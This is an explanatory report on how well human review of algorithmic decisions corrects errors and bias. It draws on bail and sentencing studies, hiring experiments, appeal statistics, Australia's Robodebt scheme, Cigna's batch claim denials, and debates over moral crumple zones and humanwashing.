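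Albright's later study, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025), suggests that judges also used the recommendations unequally. Kentucky's judges had access to the risk scores before June 2011, so Albright could separate the effect of the recommendations from that of the scores. The study compared changes in bail for low-risk and moderate-risk cases, which got the new recommendation, with changes for high-risk cases, which did not. Decisions without money bail became 50 percent more common in low-risk and moderate-risk cases. Some judges may have ignored the score until the law made them consider it, so part of that rise might reflect the score itself. After allowing for this, Albright attributes an increase of 30 to 40 percent to the recommendation for cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

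Albright's explanation is that judges who follow a recommendation can share the blame with the people who designed it if a released defendant commits a crime. However, Albright also found that judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score, even though the recommendation was the same for both. The wish to share blame does not by itself explain this difference.

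Green and Chen studied how such differences might arise. They built a risk model from the records of 47,141 defendants and asked 554 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to estimate the risk that defendants would be arrested or miss court if released. Each person saw 25 profiles, including race and gender. One group also saw the model's estimate. The researchers measured its influence on the judgement of each defendant as

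I = (t − c) / (r − c)

where c is the average estimate from people who did not see the model's score, t is the average from people who did, and r is the score. If people without the score say 30 percent, the score is 50 percent and people who see it say 40 percent, the influence is 0.5, meaning that they moved halfway towards it.

When the model's risk score was higher than participants' own estimate, it influenced them 25.9 percent more strongly if the defendant was Black. Participants were also 36.4 percent more likely to estimate a risk above the score for Black defendants. Both following the score and overriding it therefore widened the racial gap in risk estimates. Participants were less accurate than the model even when they could see its score, and their opinions of its fairness were unrelated to how fair it was.

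These were laypeople making predictions, so the percentages may not apply to judges, who also have to weigh more than risk. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) points out that better predictions may not lead to better decisions if a score makes people care more about risk and less about everything else. NeurIPS's *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a summary of their experiments on pretrial release and lending, reports that people who saw risk scores became more risk-averse. If a bank wants to widen access to credit, even a fair score could defeat that purpose by making its officers more cautious.

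### The randomised trial in Dane County

The first randomised trial of a risk score with real judges began in Dane County, Wisconsin, in 2017. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, scores an arrested person on age and about eight items of criminal history, but not on race or gender. A further formula turns the scores into a recommendation. Staff gave the judge the scores and the recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed 1,891 cases from the first year.

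The tool made hardly any difference overall. The judge released about three-quarters of people on a signed promise to return, with or without it, and required cash bail from the rest. The published counts make it possible to compare groups:

| Share released without cash bail | Judge alone | Judge with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 79% | 84% |
| Men | 74% | 72% |
| White people | 77% | 75% |
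| Non-white people | 73% | 74% |

The gap between women and men grew from about 5 percentage points to 12. That increase is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it could be due to chance, and Imai and colleagues call their evidence on gender suggestive. The racial gap shrank from about 4 points to 1, and chance could explain that change even more easily.

In a follow-up, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) compared the judge with the tool acting alone, a comparison that matters more for human review. As in the bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues, the researchers could not see how people would have behaved after a more lenient decision, so they calculated the whole range of differences between the judge and the tool that were consistent with the trial's data.

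Even at the favourable end of that range, following the tool alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did, especially clearly for non-white people. When the judge saw the tool's recommendation, they departed from it in 232 of 948 cases, and in 162 of those they released someone without the recommended cash bail. In this case, human review spared people unnecessary cash bail and particularly helped a disadvantaged group.

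Seeing the tool's recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and the judge's overrides were not reliably correct. Ben-Michael and colleagues also show that whether the judge or the tool does better depends on how bad each kind of error is considered to be. If the aim is to get people to appear in court, their data favour the judge when an unnecessary demand for bail is considered at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then fails to appear. Below that ratio the data are inconclusive, and they do not favour the tool at any ratio.

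The Wisconsin result seems to conflict with the New York simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which an algorithm reduced both jailing and racial disparities. But that simulation tested a far more complicated model and compared it with different judges. The Wisconsin data are interim and come from one county, so they can't show that judges in general are fairer than algorithms. A systematic review of 21 articles by Lawson and colleagues, cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found little evidence that risk tools affect racial groups differently, but it found few high-quality studies.

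### Why the results differ

These studies differ in almost every feature that might matter, so one has to be careful about attributing their results to any single feature.

| Study | Who reviewed | What they saw | Freedom to depart | Fairness measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaudeul and colleagues | 1,411 bankers and HR staff | Applicants' details and the AI's grades | Either applicant in each pair | Effect of gender and nationality on choices | Fair AI removed gender bias but not nationality bias; generic AI turned it against women |
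| Kaya and Bogers | Recruiters at Jobindex | CVs without names, and an optional list | Could ignore the list and search | Women's selection rate over men's | Review narrowed the AI's gap |
| Wilson and colleagues | 528 people online | Five CVs that signalled race, and advice | Any three candidates | Preference between equally good candidates | Reviewers mostly copied the AI's bias |
| Green and Chen | 554 people online | Profiles with race, and a risk score | Any estimate | The score's influence by race | The score raised estimates more for Black defendants |
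| Stevenson and Doleac | Virginia judges | The case and a sentencing recommendation | Could depart, and often did | Departures by race | Longer sentences for Black offenders |
| Albright | Kentucky judges | The case, a score and a recommendation | Could still set money bail | Departures at the same risk | Less leniency for Black defendants |
| Ben-Michael and colleagues | A judge in Dane County | The case, scores and a recommendation | Could accept, change or ignore it | Unnecessary cash bail by group | The judge was less harsh than the tool |

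Human review is more likely to make outcomes fairer when reviewers start out fairer than the AI. They did in Denmark and Wisconsin, where review narrowed the gap or avoided needless harshness. The people who screened CVs for Wilson and colleagues were also fairer than the AI at the start, but they copied its bias. Reviewers also need to be willing to disagree with the AI and to have some basis for doing so.

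Frequent overrides don't guarantee fairer outcomes, because the effect depends on which groups they help or hurt. Judges in Virginia often overrode their tool, and their overrides were associated with longer sentences for Black offenders. The judge in Dane County overrode a tool in about a quarter of cases, mostly to spare people cash bail.

Extra information may explain some of the difference. The Dane County judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the lawyers. Jobindex's recruiters could read whole CVs and run their own searches. Green and Chen's participants saw the facts the model had used, plus the defendant's race and gender, so they had little except their own assumptions to correct the model with.

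Information can also mislead judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova and colleagues of 62 judges, some of whom made better decisions than the algorithm by overriding it. These judges were less likely to release people in cases involving aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although having such an address did little to predict misconduct. But the study measured accuracy, and nobody has shown that the better judges also treated groups more equally.

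Another possible explanation is whether reviewers know which group a person belongs to. Jobindex hid names and photographs, while the experiments showed gender, nationality or race, and the judges usually saw the defendant in person. The Jobindex study did not test whether masking made the difference, because every recruiter worked with masked CVs. In Dane County, the racial gap did not widen even though nobody hid the defendant's race.

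Reviewers' incentives could also affect fairness. Albright's evidence that recommendations shield judges from blame concerns leniency in general. The same effect might help a disadvantaged group if a lenient recommendation made releasing its members less risky for judges. It might harm the group if reviewers expected to be blamed only for bad outcomes involving its members. An experiment could test this by varying who is held accountable for a bad outcome while keeping the advice the same.

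Some of the disagreement comes from using different measures of fairness. In Dane County, the tool may have widened the gap between men and women by sparing women unnecessary cash bail. That would be less fair if fairness means equal release rates, but an improvement for women if it means avoiding needless harshness. It would have done men little harm unless the stricter decisions about them were also unnecessary. The Danish recruiters moved closer to equal selection rates, but nobody knows whether they treated equally qualified women and men more alike.

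Only a few of these explanations have been properly tested. Wilson and colleagues varied the direction and strength of the AI's bias and showed that both carried over to reviewers. Gaudeul and colleagues showed that professionals in their experiment did not discount an AI just because they knew it might discriminate. How masking, reading time, extra information and personal liability affect fairness is still largely guesswork. Jobindex could test some of these effects cheaply by randomly choosing which jobs come with a recommended list and how much time recruiters get for each job.

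## Appeals by the people affected

The reviewers discussed so far work for the organisation that makes the decision, and many of them never speak to the affected person. A loan officer could read our applicant's whole file and still not realise that the debt was repaid, because only the applicant has the letter confirming it. An appeal lets the applicant present that letter.

A system is contestable if affected people can, in practice, challenge its decisions and get them changed. In *Contestable AI by Design*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022) drew on 19 earlier papers to describe five features of such a system, including explanations and a way to request human review, and six practices for its developers. The researchers want developers to plan for disputes from the start, because an organisation that adds a complaints form after launch may not have kept the records it needs to answer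 a complaint.

### What an appeal needs

Before the applicant can appeal, the bank must tell them that it refused the loan, that software scored the application, and how they can object.

People who appeal need reasons they can use to challenge the decision. If a bank refuses a loan because of a debt the applicant doesn't owe, a counterfactual explanation would expose the error by showing that the loan would have been approved without that debt. Alfrink and colleagues also want organisations to justify the decision, which means defending the rule as well as describing how the software applied it. People refused because of their postcode may have no incorrect data to dispute, but they may still object strongly to the rule. To give either kind of reason months later, the bank must have stored the inputs, the decision rules and the state of the model at the time of the decision.

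The applicant also needs a way to add facts, such as the lender's letter. Alfrink and colleagues think a real challenge requires the applicant and the bank to exchange arguments as well. In their view, this rules out a fully automated appeal, because software can explain how it reached a result but not why the result is right. A language model can write such a justification, but it may not reflect how the result was actually reached.

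Someone who did not make the original decision should hear the appeal, because the officer who signed the refusal may anchor on it and would have to admit a mistake to reverse it. Alfrink and colleagues say that reviewers need the authority to change the decision and information beyond the AI's output, and that a successful appeal should lead to a reversal, a new decision or compensation.

The bank also needs a deadline for its answer, because a late reversal may not save the purchase of the flat.

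Finally, reversals should lead to corrections in the system. When a reviewer overturns a refusal, someone should find out what went wrong and whether the same fault affected other applicants.

An appeal can fail at any of the five steps before that one. If 90 percent of the wrongly refused applicants who reached each step got through it, only 59 percent would get through all five (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

These requirements are plausible, but researchers have hardly tested them. Many of the 19 papers do not report on systems that anyone tried out, and Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2024) note in *Envisioning Contestability Loops* that researchers have evaluated little of this knowledge with practitioners. The framework also assumes there is time for a dispute, so it suits decisions about loans or benefits better than those of a self-driving car.

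### How many people appeal, and how many win

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. Almost all members need their insurer's advance approval for some kinds of care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, in full or in part. People appealed 11.5 percent of these denials, and insurers wholly or partly overturned 80.7 percent of those appealed.

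Appeals therefore changed about 380,000 decisions, or 9 percent of all denials, and some 3.6 million denials went unchallenged. People with a strong case are probably more likely to appeal, so the share of mistakes among the unchallenged denials may be lower than the 80 percent overturned on appeal. But if even 20 percent were mistakes, more than 700,000 unchallenged denials were wrongful, nearly twice as many as appeals overturned.

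KFF adds that some requests may have lacked the required documents, in which case the insurer had grounds for its initial denial. Reversal rates ranged from 51 percent at Kaiser to 95.5 percent at Centene, which also had one of the highest denial rates. An insurer that reverses 19 out of 20 appealed denials may be denying care too readily, although missing documents could explain some of these reversals too.

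Insurers use AI to review requests, but the data they report to the government do not show which denials it influenced, so these figures are not specific to AI.

The figures on social media appeals are also incomplete. The EU's Digital Services Act lets users challenge a platform's decisions, such as removing a post or suspending an account. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaints systems, and the platforms reversed 30 percent of them. The Commission does not say how many of the original decisions were made by software, or what share of all decisions users appealed.

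HateAid, an organisation that supports victims of online abuse, found lower success rates when it tested how platforms respond to reports of illegal content. In its test, 24 percent of internal complaints succeeded in 2024 but only 7.2 percent in 2025, according to *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026), a question to the Commission from a member of the European Parliament. These rates are not directly comparable with the Commission's total, which covers decisions against users' own posts and accounts.

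Users can also take a dispute to an independent body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. Where the centre could see the disputed content, it disagreed with the platform in 59 percent of cases, which include complaints about posts the platform had left up. For removed posts, the figure was 52 percent. The report does not separate automated decisions from human ones either.

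The centre made 72 percent of its decisions in the user's favour by default because it never received the content. Most of these cases concerned suspended accounts. More than 5,000 eligible users challenged a suspension, but the centre could review fewer than 150. Platforms sometimes said they could not find the post that had led to the suspension. The centre took 65 days on average to reach a decision. Its decisions do not bind the platforms, so a user who wins may still not get the account back, and the centre gets no consistent data on whether platforms comply.

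The process can work as intended when a platform cooperates. In March 2025, a Romanian user disputed a TikTok suspension for hate speech. TikTok supplied the post in May, and the centre found that the post did not break TikTok's rules. TikTok then followed the centre's recommendation to restore the post and cancel the penalty on the account.

### How appeals can add unfairness

Suppose a model makes equally many wrongful denials in two groups, but people in one group appeal four times as often:

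| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials | 500 | 500 |
| Appeals | 100 (20%) | 25 (5%) |
| Successful appeals (80%) | 80 | 20 |
| Errors that remain | 420 | 480 |

The appeal panel treats both groups alike, and yet group B ends up with 60 more errors than group A. If W is the number of wrongful denials in each group, s the success rate, and a and b the shares who appeal, the gap is

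W × s × (a − b) = 500 × 0.8 × 0.15 = 60

A panel that corrected more of the errors appealed to it would widen the gap between the groups. If every one of these appeals succeeded, 400 errors would remain in group A and 475 in group B. Abolishing appeals would make the groups equal again, but only by leaving 100 more people wrongly denied.

The numbers are invented, but real appeal rates do vary widely. Among Medicare Advantage insurers, they ranged from 1.6 percent of denials at Kaiser to 19.9 percent at CVS Health. These rates compare insurers rather than groups of patients, so they suggest that an insurer's procedures, or the kind of care it denies, can affect how many people appeal.

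Alfrink and colleagues recognise that appeals can shift the burden onto individuals. They suggest letting people talk directly with the decision-maker, allowing others to represent them, and publishing past cases so that people can compare their treatment with that of others. In the formula, these measures help only if they raise b more than a. Free legal help that mostly reaches group A, for example, would widen the gap.

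How the organisation uses its reversals matters at least as much. If it only retrains the model on them, the model gets 80 corrections from group A and 20 from group B, and may improve mainly for group A, which already appeals more. Suppose half of the errors in each group come from the same faulty debt register. One successful appeal could prompt the bank to recheck every file that used the register, which would correct 250 errors in each group. Appeals about the remaining errors would then correct 40 in group A and 10 in group B, leaving 210 and 240. The gap between the groups would be half what it would be without the recheck, and many people who never appealed would benefit.

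### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used software to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The software took each person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with the fortnightly income the person had reported to Centrelink, the welfare agency.

Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Their tax record would show A$26,000. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 each, so they would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. The law required the agency to use people's actual earnings in each fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed the data for the official inquiry, had warned about the averaging in 2017, according to ANU Reporter's *Income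 averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

The scheme used simple arithmetic, not AI, but an organisation could treat objections to an AI model's output in the same way. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* describes letters asking people to disprove the claim or pay. To disprove it, they had to find payslips and bank statements, some of them years old. Victoria Legal Aid, which represented some of the people affected, reports that the scheme raised more than half a million inaccurate debts. It says clients had debt collectors sent after them or found money missing from their payments without warning.

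The burden of proof can matter more than the quality of the reviewer. Suppose 1,000 people receive a demand for a debt they do not owe, and only 400 can still find their payslips. If the agency has to prove each debt, it should fail in all 1,000 cases. If the recipients have to disprove the debt, the 600 without payslips will have to pay, even if a careful and independent reviewer hears every appeal.

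Objections did little to correct the system. A statement from the Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, accuses earlier ministers of ignoring concerns from victims, public servants and legal experts for almost five years. The statement comes from their political opponents, but the scheme did continue until Victoria Legal Aid challenged its legality in the Federal Court in 2019. The government then reduced to zero all debts based on income averaging. The court case succeeded where individual objections had not, because it challenged the method, so other people did not have to find payslips to dispute their own debts.

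Compensation has taken much longer. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* states that a first settlement paid about A$112 million in 2022, and that the Federal Court approved another A$475 million on 23 June 2026. According to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, about 125,000 people registered for the second sum, which comes to an average of A$3,800 each. Those who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028. The Royal Commission's final report in 2023 recommended a body to monitor automated government decisions, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

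Australian welfare recipients may still have to disprove some debts. University of Sydney's *The ghost of Robodebt* (2025) discusses a court ruling on an older unlawful method that Centrelink used until 2020, affecting almost three million people. Two of the three judges suggested that if Centrelink lacked the evidence to prove its claim, the burden of proof could shift to a recipient who appeared to have under-reported income, even by accident. The third judge objected that the agency could then wait until the evidence had disappeared. In the year after an ombudsman found the method unlawful, recipients lodged 531 appeals, fewer than one for every 5,000 people affected.

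### Feeling fairly treated and being fairly treated

Organisations often defend human review by saying that people find it fairer. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) tested this claim using a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals, based on one that Amsterdam had proposed. They first interviewed 21 people who rented out property. Many wanted an official who could correct the software's errors, and some wanted the owner to have a chance to argue their case.

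The researchers then showed each of 223 other people one of several versions of the system. In some versions, the AI alone decided whether to send the owner a warning. In the others, the AI flagged the property, and an official assessed the evidence and decided. Participants rated the decision-maker's ability, benevolence (goodwill towards the owner) and integrity (adherence to acceptable principles).

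The versions with an official scored higher on ability, integrity and benevolence. On a scale from −3 to 3, average benevolence was −0.49 with an official and −1.68 without one, so participants still doubted the decision-maker's goodwill when a person was in charge. People who rated ability and integrity higher also rated the process as fairer. Benevolence made no significant difference after the researchers controlled for ability and integrity. Human involvement also made no significant difference to perceived fairness in two earlier experiments, where a person only supervised the software. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that people value a human who makes the decision rather than one who only supervises.

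However, participants only read a description of the official's role, so they would have given the same ratings even if the real official approved every flag without opening the file. They also judged a story about somebody else. Those who agreed with the rental rules rated integrity slightly higher, so the ratings partly reflect support for the policy.

To measure whether people are treated fairly, researchers have to count wrongful warnings, see who receives them and check how many the official corrects. People's sense of fairness can differ from how fairly they are treated. A landlord who broke the rules may resent a correct warning, and an innocent landlord may accept a wrongful one because an official signed it. In the experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues, different highlights changed how fair people thought an AI was, although its recommendations stayed the same. A reassuring description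 of human review could leave more errors uncorrected if it persuades people not to appeal, but Yurrita and colleagues did not test that.

### Whose judgement oversight protects

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that research on human oversight wrongly focuses on whether a judge, doctor or caseworker can exercise sound judgement while using AI, and neglects whether the affected person can still understand, question and influence the decision.

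Most of the experiments on explanations and interfaces measured whether participants rejected wrong recommendations about applicants or defendants who never had a chance to speak. A reviewer could become very good at judging files this way and still have no way to learn that an applicant had repaid a debt if the file doesn't mention it.

Ji's argument, which extends beyond appeals, is that tools that show people how to get a better result take the organisation's goal as given. An applicant might learn from an explanation that they need to earn €15,000 more, without being prompted to ask whether the bank should put so much weight on income. Ji is mainly concerned with large life choices, such as a career, and offers a philosophical argument rather than data on how often people lose the opportunity to question such goals.

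Relying too heavily on the affected person can leave many mistakes uncorrected. In the calculation above, 95 percent of the wrongly denied people in group B never appeal. A careful officer who catches mistakes before the refusals go out helps these people without their having to do anything. Ji's point better supports adding a hearing than spending less on reviewers.

People can also contest a system before it makes any decisions. Alfrink and colleagues recommend involving affected groups, or their representatives, while developers are still choosing the data and the goal, and they warn that a single consultation can end up being only for show. Amsterdam's council of welfare recipients won some changes to the city's fraud model, but the city piloted it despite the council's objections.

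Even people inside an organisation may not know who can change a system. In a workshop described in AlgoSoc's *Interactive workshop* (2025), participants played the developers, reviewers or affected people in two real cases. Every group felt powerless and assumed the others had more control. This was a small role-play exercise, but if real staff think the same way, a reviewer who receives an applicant's objection may believe only the developers can act on it, while the developers wait for the reviewer to raise it.

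## Who answers for a decision that a person has signed off

The letter refusing our applicant's loan has a loan officer's name at the bottom. Suppose the officer had two minutes for the file and never reached the proof of repayment on page nine. Other people had more control over the outcome:

| Who | What they control | What they should be able to explain |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The model, its training data and its tests | Which kinds of error the tests found |
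| The bank's leadership | Whether to use the model, for what goal and with which threshold | Why they thought the model and the officers together were good enough |
| The manager | Caseloads, targets, training and the design of the screen | Why officers get two minutes for each file |
| The officer | This one file | What they read and why they agreed with the model |

It seems fair to hold each person responsible for what they controlled. The officer should answer for ignoring evidence there was time to read, and the manager for allowing only two minutes for the review. But the officer is the easiest to blame, because the officer's name is on the letter. A bad result can also be hard to trace to one person, particularly, as Chiodo and colleagues point out, when the software and the reviewer have gone back and forth many times.

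An article in Tech Policy Press argues that reviewers get responsibility without power, and that executives and the people who design the review process should answer for decisions instead. On social networks, for example, software flags suspicious posts and removes some of them at once, so human moderators judge only the flagged posts that remain. The article adds that a company with enough staff to review every decision properly would not need the software. That claim is too strong, because in the MASAI trial at least one radiologist read every mammogram and the AI still cut the reading work by 44 percent.

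### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human.

One of her cases is the 2018 Uber crash described earlier. Uber's software misclassified the pedestrian. The Volvo's own safety features would probably have stopped the car in time, but they were off whenever Uber's software was driving. Within days, news sites were replaying a video of the safety driver looking down. The local police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault, and did not rule out charges against the driver.

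The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, later found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also listed contributing failings by Uber, including poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers and too little effort to stop them becoming complacent. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation (Reuters, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*, 2023). Prosecutors did not charge Uber (IoT World Today, *Uber Driver Pleads Guilty in Self-Driving Crash*).

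The driver was partly to blame, since she was supposed to be watching the road. But Uber had given one person a monotonous job that people are known to do badly, with no automatic braking as a backup. The investigators recognised both failures, but prosecutors charged only the driver.

Elish finds a similar pattern in aviation. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the blame falls on the pilot alone. In the same way, a bank can make every wrongful refusal count as the loan officer's mistake by calling its model's output "advice" and the officer "the decision-maker".

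The operator does not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The operators could hardly have known, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiries traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish suggests that moral crumple zones tend to form right after a highly publicised accident, but her argument rests on a handful of cases and their press coverage, so it can't show how often this happens. In slower, less publicised cases, such as wrongful loan refusals, a signature may be useful to an organisation mainly as proof that somebody made a decision.

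### How Cigna's doctors signed off denials

In many American states, a doctor employed by a health insurer must review a claim before the insurer can reject it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how this worked at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers. A system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", compared each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna accepted it. If the patient's diagnosis was not on the list, the system marked the claim for denial. Doctors signed off these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign off 50. PxDx used a list rather than a trained model, but an insurer could have doctors sign off an AI system's denials in the same way.

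Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to 100 hours of work, compared with 10,000 hours at two minutes per claim.

Cigna's savings depended on nobody reading the files. In 2014, it considered adding a nerve test to the list, expecting to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million. Former executives said that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process. At $200 each, processing those denials would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the savings.

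Each Cigna denial letter carried a doctor's name, but an executive's team had designed the system and, according to a former official, the company's lawyers had approved it. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. It expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed the denial of a $350 blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

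Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete". It denied that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. It also said that the system speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that it doesn't deny anyone care because the review happens after treatment. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built PxDx, defended it by saying that it stopped payments Cigna had a right to refuse, and that checking each one by hand would mean hiring many more doctors.

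Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in 2023. The company called the suit "baseless" and said that only a small subset of services go through PxDx, according to Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*. It also argued that it had met the health plans' requirement that a medical director decide what is medically necessary, because its doctors used the system. In March 2025 the judge rejected that reading of the plans, writing that it would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025).

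The judge allowed part of the case to continue but dismissed the rest, including the claims of three patients whose bills, according to Cigna, had not gone through PxDx. His ruling settled whether the suit could go ahead, not whether Cigna had broken the law. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied violating federal benefits law and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". By 24 August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed giving the plaintiffs until 29 October to ask the court to let the case cover other patients. The court had set the trial for November 2027.

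The patients sued Cigna rather than its doctors, so this is not a clear example of a moral crumple zone. The doctors' signatures still mattered, because Cigna relied on the doctors' role to defend the process.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, who ran the risk-score experiments with Chen, argues that governments make the same mistake when they let an agency use a doubtful algorithm as long as a person makes the final decision. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, begins with 41 laws, proposed laws, guidelines and other policy documents. He sorts them by what they ask of people:

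- Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means.
- Fourteen stress that people must keep their discretion to depart from the algorithm.
- Seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

Green then argues that people can't reliably provide what any of these policies call for. An agency can escape a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having someone approve each output. Discretion does not help much if people usually override algorithms in the wrong cases. Policies that ask for "meaningful" involvement never define it, but they suggest that reviewers should understand the algorithm, be able to disagree with it and not rely on it too heavily. He argues that the power to disagree often leads to worse decisions, that explanations have not made people better at spotting errors, and that automation bias persists after training. For example, police officers in London thought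 that matches from a facial recognition system were right three times as often as they were.

Green thinks officials become more willing to adopt flawed systems when they believe in a safeguard that doesn't work. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court had doubts about COMPAS but allowed judges to consider its scores at sentencing, provided the scores did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction in this reasoning, because if a score may never change a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it may, the court's doubts about its quality still matter.

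A human reviewer also gives leaders someone to blame. After Detroit's police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the software blamed the officers. The police chief also blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said the detective had been disciplined, though he had himself said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because the chief chose to introduce the system and the companies chose to supply it.

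Green proposes that an agency should have to justify a system before using it, not that algorithms should run without reviewers. The process has two stages. In the first, the agency writes a report showing that the use crosses no "red line", such as violating basic rights, and that the algorithm suits the decision. A well-tested algorithm could make most decisions that follow fixed rules. When a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. In cases between these two, people should also decide by themselves unless tests show that the algorithm improves their decisions. The agency would test the arrangement on laypeople and then on its own staff, and plan how to monitor it afterwards. In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report and can reject it. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments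 need the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

The evidence on overrides is less one-sided than Green suggests. The judge in Dane County spared people unnecessary cash bail by departing from the recommendations, and Jobindex's recruiters narrowed the AI's gender gap. Most of that evidence appeared after his article. His proposal also places a heavier burden of proof on algorithms than on the people they would replace. Amsterdam discovered its caseworkers' bias only because it had tested them against a model. An agency should therefore have to test its existing process too.

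Walter (2023), in *Human Oversight Done Right*, replies that human oversight can prevent harm and that lawmakers should require tests of it for each high-risk use. The simplest test compares the results with a reviewer to the results the system would have produced alone. Walter cites an experiment in which feedback on past decisions improved people's performance. In the same experiment, explaining a biased algorithm helped people notice the bias but did not improve their decisions. Walter says Green wants to abandon oversight, but Green does not propose that. Walter and Green agree that somebody should show that oversight works before relying on it.

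### Humanwashing and trust

Companies also advertise human review to reassure customers. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare this with greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is. They particularly object to the word "loop" in "human in the loop". The word suits a remote-controlled robot, which sends sensor information to a person and receives instructions back. A person who approves a loan decision is usually not in such a loop, and the phrase leaves unclear what that person can see or change.

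One suggested test is to ask whether the person is helping to train the system or taking part in live decisions and, if the decisions are live, what effect the person has and what evidence there is for it. Under this test, a claim of human involvement with no evident effect is likely to be humanwashing. That conclusion is a little too quick, because an organisation may have a good reviewer and never have measured the effect. It is still reasonable to expect evidence from an organisation that uses its reviewers as a selling point.

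Telling people that a human reviews an AI's decisions can reassure them even when the review is ineffective. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a review of psychology research, reports strong evidence that people are more willing to accept AI when a human is involved, but limited evidence that this reduces risk. Patients may assume that a doctor could explain the AI's diagnosis, take their circumstances into account or answer for a mistake. If the doctor can do none of these things, patients trust the system more without being any safer. However, the size of the effect may depend on the human's role. In the experiments that Yurrita and colleagues discuss, people did not see a process as significantly fairer when a human only supervised it.

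### Replies that give the reviewer another purpose

Green's evidence mostly concerns whether people correct errors, which is only one of the nine roles that Crootof, Kaminski and Price list. Others include giving reasons for a decision, protecting the dignity of the person affected and being someone who can be held liable. A reviewer who rarely improves a bank's predictions might still be worth employing to hear applicants and explain refusals.

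This reply works only if the organisation gives the reviewer what the chosen role requires. Officers who explain refusals need time to talk to applicants, and officers who take responsibility for decisions need the power to change them. Without that power, an officer becomes a moral crumple zone, blamed for results they couldn't change. A bank that advertises its officers as a check on errors also can't say, after they miss most of the errors, that they were there for the sake of dignity.

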